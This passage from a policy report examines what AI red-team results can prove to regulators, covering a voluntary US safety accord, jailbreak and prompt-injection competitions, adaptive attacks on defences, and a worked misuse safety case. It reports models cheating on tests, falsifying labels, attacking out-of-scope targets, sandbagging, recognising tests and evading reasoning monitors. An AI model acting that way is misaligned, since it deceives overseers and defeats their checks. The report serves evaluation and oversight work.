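None of these layers expressly requires red teaming, and an outside evaluator might satisfy the third just by reviewing the company's procedures and records. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. PYMNTS points out that the Accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Critics quoted in Nautilus's *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* object that "alignment" and "robust internal controls" have no definition or measure.

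*Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fall short. The signed text contains none. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

The wording leaves it unclear whether the companies have promised to adopt the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment points out that the companies only "believe" each of them "should" adopt the layers, and that they use "will" only when agreeing to meet regularly to set standards. But the text also describes the companies as "committed to doing this", which looks more like a promise. The meetings also carry a legal risk, because rivals that agree on how to develop products can face antitrust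 claims. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Both descriptions are accurate. The signatories have left open the possibility of turning the four layers into law "over time".

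On 3 December 2026 the administration and the six companies set the first deadlines. The White House's wording, quoted in CNA (2026), distinguishes three commitments from one aim.

| Milestone | Deadline | White House wording | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | Commitment |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" | Commitment |
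| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed to" | Commitment |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" | Aim |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the White House meeting with six companies "adds heft" to the agreement. The deadlines make it easier to spot a company that does nothing, but a company can hire an auditor by 31 December without the auditor having tested anything by then. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", which officials and companies have yet to define fully, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The White House's wording also leaves it unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write its own.

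### How earlier pledges have fared

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known voluntary pledges alone wouldn't be enough. Companies have since made more specific promises, with mixed results.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they set. Four more companies joined later. By March 2025, METR counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 companies. The pledge therefore produced documents that no law then required, but eight companies had missed the deadline.

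Later that month Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, and about three weeks later it published a first account of the model's safety testing. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments, and because the pledge was voluntary, nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

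Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is more serious evidence against relying on pledges. The company had promised to pause development of a model if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Its revised policy dropped that promise, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a cautious company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. But the same argument supports a law that binds every company. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for regulation of every frontier developer in the United States, with compulsory third-party audits.

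### Could anyone enforce the Accord?

The Accord has no enforcement clause, but a company that makes a false public claim about its safety work may still break consumer law. The FTC can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency has used this power for decades against companies that broke their published privacy promises.

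The FTC could prove deception most easily if the claim were specific. If a company announced on 31 December that an independent auditor was checking its safeguards, but had hired no one, the FTC could compare the announcement with the company's contracts. A claim that controls are "robust" would be much harder to disprove, and missing a deadline that a company only aimed to meet would rarely count as deception. The agency would also need evidence that customers cared about the claim. A first case would usually lead to an order to stop the deception, with fines only if the company later broke that order.

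The FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, so it may see documents that the Accord lets them keep private. But it may not be willing to act. Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the December deadlines with the companies. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, called big tech's self-regulation "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She was also sceptical of the investigation, because Ferguson has made clear that the president decides what the agency does.

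State law offers a more direct way to enforce the Accord's controls. If a signatory writes them into its SB 53 framework, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty when the company doesn't follow them. But the company can leave the controls out of its framework, and Congress could override the state law.

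## What a red-team result can and cannot show

Under any of the six approaches, someone has to decide what follows from a test result. Supporters of licensing assume that a result can justify allowing or blocking a release. Bommasani and colleagues doubted that the science of evaluation was ready for that, and opponents of a mandate expect companies to learn to produce good-looking results. Finding a flaw and failing to find one are very unequal evidence, and the two sides often have different results in mind.

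### A flaw found and a flaw not found

If a red team makes the email assistant reveal a private message and can do it again on request, that one example is enough to prove the flaw exists. The developer can still argue that few attackers would think of the trick or that the leak would do little harm, but those arguments are about how serious the flaw is.

A red team that finds nothing has learned only that the attacks it tried didn't work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Attacker Moves Second* that experiments cannot prove a defence robust. When testers fail to break a defence, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried.

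The same logic applies to capability tests. Completing a difficult hacking task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or its testers may have given it poor tools. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that better software around one leading model raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. In 2026 AISI found that raising the usual limit on computing power also changes how capable an AI agent appears and how fast the most advanced models seem to improve.

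Testers need to check apparent successes too, because a model may appear to have solved a hard task when it has exploited a weakness in the test. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had examined for cheating had tried to cheat in its tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models, from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. Automated graders also make mistakes, so Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand.

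### What 300 failed attacks rule out

A clean result, in which every attack fails, is evidence against a high attack success rate. If each attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding and no attack affects another, the probability that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as *p* or *n* grows.

Statisticians often look for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

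(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 attacks all fail, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true success rate is 3/300, or 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent or more, the testers would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be zero, but 300 attempts can't distinguish zero from a rate just under 1 per cent.

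A 1 per cent success rate is alarming if the attacker can keep trying. The chance that 100 attacks all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With 500 attempts that chance rises above 99 per cent, and a scammer can send 500 emails for almost nothing.

| Attacks in the test, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attacks at that rate | Chance in 10,000 attacks |
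|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | More than 99% | More than 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | More than 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | More than 99% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

An attacker who makes a third as many attempts as the testers could therefore still have a 63 per cent chance of getting in. Five testers making 60 attempts each take a few days to reach 300. A popular product may face that many attacks in an hour, a rate no red team can match by hand.

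### Attackers learn from their failures

The formula treats attacks as independent, like rolls of a die, but many real attempts are near copies of one another. If a team tries ten ideas and words each in 30 ways, it may have done little more than ten independent tests. If every attempt fails, the report will show 300 failed attacks, but the upper limit after ten independent failures is about 26 per cent.

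A skilled attacker also uses each failure to choose the next attempt, so the chance of success can rise as the attack goes on. Once an attack works, the attacker can often repeat it with nearly 100 per cent success. The success rate in a test report therefore depends on the system tested and the skill of the attackers.

Nasr and colleagues measured how large the difference can be, using 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (the scammer's trick on the email assistant). Some defences added instructions for the model, while others retrained it, filtered its inputs or outputs, or relied on a secret that the attacker supposedly didn't know. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying a fixed list of old attacks or a generic automated method.

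The researchers then attacked each defence with methods they had adapted to it. They used automated searches that kept successful attacks and revised failed ones, and they ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The success rate exceeded 90 per cent against most of the defences. A standard set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2 per cent against one retrained model, Meta SecAlign, while the adapted search reached 96 per cent in the same setting.

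The automated search succeeded against a defence called MELON 76 per cent of the time with no information about how MELON worked, and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge of it. On a selected group of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A company that runs only automated attacks can therefore miss flaws that people would find.

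Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence separately, whereas commercial products often combine several. They used generous computing power, and they warn that the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They also accept that filters still stop unsophisticated attackers. Despite these limits, the study is strong evidence against accepting a near-zero attack success rate from a fixed test, because an official who had read only the original reports would have approved most of the 12 defences.

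Attackers also differ greatly. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest in which 217 active players attempted 11 challenges. About 98 per cent solved the introductory task, and about 34 per cent solved the last, which had several layers of defence. If a company had picked one of those players at random to test the final system, it would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of a clean report. If it had picked three to work separately, the chance that all three would fail would still have been about 29 per cent. Some players may have failed because they ran out of time or interest rather than because they lacked skill, but the company wouldn't have known why its own tester failed either.

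### What the public competitions measured

Open competitions reduce dependence on a single team. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from AISI and Gray Swan AI, a company that makes red-teaming tools, describes the largest so far. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for prizes worth $171,800 by attacking AI agents built on 22 models from the leading developers. The agents had simulated tools and jobs in fields such as finance, healthcare and customer support, and in each of the 44 scenarios the attacker tried to make the agent break a given rule. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

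The attackers made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. They got every model to break its rules repeatedly and achieved every type of violation. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. That matters for the email assistant because anyone can send it material to read.

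The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. With one attempt per scenario, the models failed in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. The organisers had chosen these attacks because they worked, so the figures overstate what an ordinary attacker would achieve. They are realistic for an attacker who copies proven attacks.

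A successor study, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, early 2026), tested 13 newer models and set attackers a harder goal. They had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, also leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. In one scenario, an assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline without knowing why.

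| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models and scenarios | 22 models, 44 scenarios | 13 models, 41 scenarios |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes divided by attempts | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Success rate as published | 12.7% of user sessions on average | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |

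The published attack success rates for 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable. The 2025 organisers divided successes by user sessions, in which a person could make many attempts, while the 2026 organisers divided them by attempts. This difference could make agents seem to have become much safer in a year, but dividing both by attempts gives almost the same rate. Even the recalculated rates don't show whether agents became safer, because the models, scenarios and goals had all changed. If a law set a maximum attack success rate without defining the denominator, a developer could pass by choosing a different one.

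Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in 2026, succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so the number of flaws a red team reports depends heavily on how long it works.

Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their results. Their attackers could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess. But their attackers had only one turn and couldn't respond to what the agent did next. A small number of skilled participants produced a large share of the successes, and participants put more effort into some models and scenarios than others.

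### Measuring safeguards in expert hours

AISI also measures how well a safeguard works by recording how long a skilled attacker needs to defeat it. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests about as accurately as it would with no safeguards. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological weapons, an expert needed about ten minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. The second system's safeguards took more than seven hours to defeat and required a new attack.

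That is an improvement of about 40 times, and its practical effect is easier to see than that of a percentage. A defence that takes an expert a working day to break will stop many people who would have spent only ten minutes trying. It also gives the developer more time to notice and block a suspicious user. AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of protection and to faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks.

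The comparison covers two systems and one of the best-defended subjects, so it isn't an industry average. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the AISI researcher Davies, reports a difference between subjects almost as striking as the difference between systems, with about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. AISI also found that basic jailbreaks anyone could find worked on some recent models. A regulator that asked only about biology might conclude that a developer's safeguards were strong when its protection against fraud was poor.

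A regulator also cannot assume that a more capable model is harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Effort and money spent on defence appear to matter more.

By December 2025, AISI had defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested, and it did so again in 2026 with GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's testers took six hours to develop an approach that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the safeguards before that update.

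Expert time has other weaknesses as a measure. A different expert might need two hours or 20, and once someone publishes the method, the next person needs only minutes. As AISI acknowledges, a model's compliance with a harmful request doesn't show that the answer was correct or that a novice could use it. Automation may be the biggest problem. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, the computing bill will be a better measure of what an attack costs than the hours a person spent.

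### What belongs beside the number

Imagine that a regulator receives two reports on the email assistant. The first gives only the result that none of 300 attacks succeeded. The second gives the same result and adds that two specialists in attacking AI agents each spent 40 hours on the testing. They knew how the filter was built, could send as many emails as they liked, and had $5,000 for automated attacks. The second report also gives the version tested and the date, and lists every idea the specialists tried.

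Unlike the first report, the second lets the regulator compare the testers with the attackers who matter. The result is somewhat reassuring about ordinary scammers, who have less skill than the testers and know less about the filter. It is nearly worthless as evidence about a foreign intelligence service, which could spend months and far more money on an attack.

The list of ideas shows how varied the 300 attempts were. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attack success rate belongs to a particular session and may not be reproducible for an audit. They suggest averaging repeated runs, which accounts for random variation in the model's answers but not for a weak choice of attacks, because a team can repeat poor attacks many times and get a stable low rate. In November 2026, AISI published a case study on tests of monitors, the systems that watch an AI agent for misbehaviour, and found that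 the choice of attack strategy can make these tests misleading.

People in the industry want clearer specifications for red teaming. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements in AI security. Specifications for rigorous red teaming, matched to the attackers a system is likely to face, came second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming to AI companies and governments and, as the paper discloses, could profit from this recommendation. RAND had the paper independently reviewed for that reason. The recommendation is still sound, because without a specified attacker nobody can tell whether the testing was adequate.

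The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the EU's Code of Practice tie testing to likely attackers, but most of the other measures, including Article 55 and SB 53, don't require developers to describe the attacker.

### When a model recognises the test

Tests of how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it face another problem, called evaluation awareness. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, and the testers may not know whether it has recognised the test.

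In a joint study in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that recognising a test made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at spotting tests.

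Joe O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* concludes from work by OpenAI, Apollo and Anthropic that frontier models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. He says a model could exploit this by underperforming on a test of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or by appearing safer and more cooperative than it is. AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sandbag when researchers told them to, but it had no evidence of models doing so on their own.

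The problem is prominent in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Apollo tested a near-final version of the model in six environments designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. This apparent improvement is harder to interpret because Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 per cent at the high setting.

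Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, partly because of this awareness and partly because it had only three days for the work. The developer was unusually frank to include this conclusion in its own release document, and a regulator would need to see it alongside the figure of 17 in 10,000.

OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by having both models continue 54,218 realistic coding tasks taken from its staff's past use. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra's output expressed suspicion of a test in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's output expressed suspicion, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence than most staged tests provide, although the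 exclusion removes only suspicion that appeared in the output.

Two other tests of Astra show how misleading a clean result can be. OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs at its maximum reasoning setting, and Astra never did. AISI ran Astra through different simulations of difficult hacking tests, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside software projects that were not part of its task in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. OpenAI acknowledges in its card that Astra might not respect every boundary just because it left the planted targets alone.

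AISI's finding is also uncertain because Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out actual mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence of danger. But AISI noted that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking real unauthorised actions. AISI was running further experiments.

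A single red-team success generally proves a flaw. If a red team extracts weapons instructions, it has proved that the safeguards can fail, whether or not the model treated the request as real. Misbehavior in a staged scenario is an exception, because it proves only that the model will misbehave in that scenario. The team must still argue that the model would do so elsewhere.

Refusals can also make a test result look more reassuring than it is. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would commit sabotage while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company, and confirmed no instances. But two of the models frequently refused to engage with the research. A model that declines a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so those runs add to the total without testing for sabotage.

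### If testers can't read the reasoning

Almost every measurement of evaluation awareness depends on the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Apollo Research (2026) calls reading this text a primary way to detect awareness when developers voluntarily give evaluators access. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it could compare Astra only with GPT-5.5.

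Access to a model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down what matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at several organisations, described readable reasoning as a unique opportunity for safety that might not last. The models that cheated in AISI's cyber tests often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked, which suggests that the concern was justified.

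OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Just telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to write less, which sometimes let it evade a monitor that read only its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform on a test, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. These findings come mainly from tests in which OpenAI encouraged evasion. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid its reasoning inside innocent text.

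AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026 and based partly on 25 expert interviews, identifies more than twenty ways current oversight could deteriorate. One is a switch to models that reason entirely in internal numbers instead of words. The experts disagreed about whether this switch will happen, and about whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave produce meaningful evidence.

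A regulator could have trouble telling a good result from a bad one. Suppose a model mentions being tested in 40 per cent of runs and its successor does so in 5 per cent. The successor may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise just as many and mention them less often. The regulator should treat 5 per cent as the minimum share of runs in which the successor recognised the test, and ask how well the developer can still read the model's reasoning. It should also ask whether the model behaves in real use as it did in the tests, which the developer can answer only after release.

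### From "security theater" to better reports

Feffer and colleagues asked in a 2024 paper whether red teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater". They found that exercises varied widely in purpose, methods and reporting, and concluded that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk came close to security theatre. Developers at the time often said that experts had spent months attacking a model, but did not explain what the experts could do or how often they succeeded.

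Reporting has improved since then. OpenAI's card for Astra gives success rates for different numbers of attempts, so it covers attackers who keep trying. OpenAI estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario, using a set of 1,810 proven attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tests Astra with automated attackers that it kept out of the model's training, so a good score can't come just from memorising familiar attacks. The card names two outside evaluators and includes their reservations. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the card to emphasise that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability.

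The same card includes OpenAI's own automated tests, in which Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of individual attempts to hijack it through outside material. Both this figure and the 8.5 per cent are accurate, but they come from different attacks and different numbers of attempts, so the choice of which to quote affects how safe the model appears. Developers still choose which measures to publish, and no common format requires them to report the same ones. It is no longer fair to call the best reports theatre, though the charge probably still fits a company that announces "extensive red teaming" and gives no further detail.

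### Claims that red teaming can support

A red team can support some claims about the email assistant very well and others hardly at all.

| Claim | Support from a red team |
|---|---|
| This attack reveals private messages | Proof, if someone else can repeat it |
| The repair stops this attack | Good evidence, if the testers also try variations |
| The new version resists attack better than the old one | Good evidence, if equally skilled testers attack both with the same time, access and budget |
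| A skilled outsider would need about a week to break in | A rough estimate, which lapses when someone publishes or automates a method |
| Fewer than 1 per cent of attacks succeed | Support only for attacks like those in the test |
| The underlying model can't write working malicious code | Limited evidence, and only if testers removed the safeguards and gave the model good tools and enough computing power |
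| The assistant will behave in use as it did in the test | Little, especially if the model recognises tests |
| The assistant is secure | None |

The laws and bills depend on different rows of the table. A duty to search for flaws and repair them, as in Article 55, relies mainly on the first three rows, where the evidence is good. Such a duty works even if the red team misses something, because each repair removes a weakness. A licence relies much more on the lower rows, because the official who grants it needs some assurance about attacks that nobody has tried. Red teaming can contribute to that assurance only alongside other evidence, for example in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

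Gottheimer's 30-day review falls between the two. If the NSA found a dangerous capability, it would have solid grounds for its recommendations. If it found none, officials would know only that their own staff had not found one in a month.

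## How a red-team result becomes evidence for a regulator

An official deciding whether an AI product is safe enough to release may receive a red-team report that none of 300 attacks succeeded. Before the official can rely on that result, someone has to show that the testers were at least as capable as the likely attackers, that they attacked the same system the company will sell, and that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. If any of these claims is false, the official could approve an unsafe product even though the test was done carefully.

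Suppose a developer wants to release an AI assistant. Tests with the safeguards off suggest that it could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer therefore has to argue that its safeguards prevent novices from getting that help, since it can't argue that the model is unable to give it. The steps below follow *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), largely the work of AISI and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The developer, its test results and its risk figures are fictional.

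### From the threat to the sign-off

The developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and how. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count only attempts that last more than two weeks. Evidence about novices doesn't apply to a trained biologist or a government laboratory. Specialists then write a set of requests that represents the help a novice would want.

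Next, the developer needs a claim that evidence could disprove. The developer claims that, with its safeguards on, the assistant will add no more than ten expected deaths a year through this kind of misuse. "Expected" means averaged over many possible years, most of them without a successful attack.

Ten outside testers spend 100 hours each trying to get answers to the requests. Under the published method, testers can send the assistant anything they like, have at least a novice's resources, and earn large sums if they succeed. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. A curve for each tester relates the number of requests fulfilled to the time spent. The curves help the developer judge whether getting past the safeguards would take more time than most novices would spend.

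The developer would ban users who kept asking about weapons, but banning its testers would give them less time to look for weaknesses. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

Nine of the ten testers get only a few useful answers. The tenth finds a universal jailbreak after 40 hours and gets answers to almost every request. The developer trains its filters to recognise this attack and orders a retest by the tenth tester and two newcomers, added because someone who has found one weakness may keep looking for others like it. Each of the three spends 60 hours trying variations on the attack and new ideas. None of them finds another universal jailbreak, and each useful answer takes them an average of a day and a half to extract.

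The developer then estimates the remaining risk with what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. If every attempt lasts equally long, their model reduces to

extra harm per year = *a* × *D* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average harm from a successful attempt. The chance of success is *p*₁ with the safeguarded assistant and *p*₀ without any assistant. The full model also allows for people who give up sooner or persist longer.

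The red team's result helps to determine *p*₁. Suppose a novice making a 20-week attempt could use ten answers a week from an unprotected assistant, so that each answer takes a tenth of a working week. Testers needed a day and a half to extract an answer from the safeguarded assistant, which adds three-tenths of a week per answer. The novice then gets 50 answers in 20 weeks instead of 200. The unprotected assistant would give 50 in five weeks, so the developer assumes that 20 weeks with the safeguarded assistant give the same chance of success as five weeks with the unprotected one.

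Experts assume ten attempts a year, each lasting 20 weeks, and an average of 1,000 deaths if one succeeds.

| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.05% | 5 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 200 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.1% | 10 |

The safeguarded assistant adds five expected deaths a year, which is within the limit of ten. But if real attackers needed only half as long as the testers to extract each answer, they would get 80 answers in 20 weeks. If that raised their chance of success to 0.3 per cent, the assistant would add 25 expected deaths a year and exceed the limit. The result can therefore depend on whether the developer hired good enough testers.

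Finally, someone with the power to refuse has to sign off on the release. That person should record the evidence they relied on, the risk they accepted and what would make them reopen the decision. Under the EU's rules, the developer makes this decision and the AI Office can challenge it. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA a say before release.

### The argument, claim by claim

A safety case sets out this reasoning in full. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the British Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument that applies to a particular use and environment. The developer of a weaker model could make a simpler case by arguing that the model is unable to cause the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how to do this for cyberattacks by dividing the main claim into narrower ones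 and supporting them with results on proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of a real attack.

Our developer can't use that simpler argument. Its top claim is that, with safeguards on, the assistant will add no more than ten expected deaths a year through biological misuse. We adapted the sub-claims below from Clymer and colleagues.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What red teaming can't settle |
|---|---|---|
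| Only the kind of misuse in the threat model could add that much risk | Experts' reading of capability tests | Whether the experts overlooked another way to cause harm |
| The test requests represent what a novice would ask | Specialists' judgement | Whether an important request is missing |
| The safeguards on sale are at least as strong as those in the test | Records of versions and settings | Whether the records are accurate |
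| The testers are more skilled than novices and have enough time, money and motivation | Their qualifications, contracts and time logs | How skilled the real attackers will be |
| The model behaves in use as it did in the test | Comparison with real use, and access to its reasoning | Whether it recognised the test |
| The risk estimate errs on the side of caution | Expert estimates and capability tests | How many people will try, how often they will succeed and how many people they will harm |
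| The developer will notice and correct a rising risk within a month | Continued red teaming, written procedures and rehearsals | Whether managers will restrict a profitable product |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Security checks and the company's commitments | Whether the company will keep its commitments |

The largest gap is in the risk estimate. A red team can measure how long it takes to get an answer from the assistant, but it can't learn how many people want to build a weapon or whether a novice with those answers could succeed in a laboratory. If there were 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the assistant would add 50 expected deaths and fail, even with the same test results.

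Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they prefer it to having no model. They suggest erring on the side of caution, though they warn that too much caution could raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily. Because the inputs are so uncertain, a single figure such as five expected deaths looks more precise than it is. A regulator should therefore ask for a range of estimates and for the assumptions that would change the decision if they were wrong.

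The method also works poorly where a few answers could enable serious harm, because one successful attack might be enough, or where the harm would follow within days, because a developer that needed a month to respond would be too late.

### Evidence from a developer's report

A regulator could receive a developer's report, an auditor's opinion or a safety case. In the invented case, the report would show that testers found a universal jailbreak and that the developer fixed it. An auditor's opinion would add an outside assessment of whether the report was accurate, and a safety case would explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. These forms can be combined. For example, an auditor could check the evidence in a safety case.

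Reports are the most common form of evidence. They include the system cards that companies publish and the Model Reports that signatories of the EU's Code send to the AI Office. *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* applies the same risk assessment process to models that California and EU law cover, so one set of tests can be used under both laws.

For a regulator to use a red-team result, the record behind it needs to contain at least the following:

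- the exact version of the model, the instructions the developer gave it and the dates of the test
- which safeguards were on, and whether they match those in the product
- what access the testers had, including to the model's reasoning and to a version without safeguards
- the number of testers, their skills, their hours and their computing budget
- every successful attack, with the number and variety of the failed attempts
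- each fix and the date the developer made it
- who retested the system, for how long, with which variations and with what result

In the invented case, a report that gave only the final result would leave out the universal jailbreak. The regulator wouldn't know that the safeguards had failed after 40 hours, or that the reassuring figures came from 180 hours of retesting by three people.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues proposed a checklist for reporting capability tests, because reports often contain too little information for outsiders to judge the quality of a test. The first version has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Outsiders can also use the checklist to assess published reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three reports from that spring.

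STREAM's first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. A report could meet all 28 criteria without showing whether anyone had attacked the product's filters. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* covers the safeguards, with five principles that form a step-by-step plan and a template for developers. A developer of a dangerous model needs both kinds of report to show what the model can do and how hard it is to misuse.

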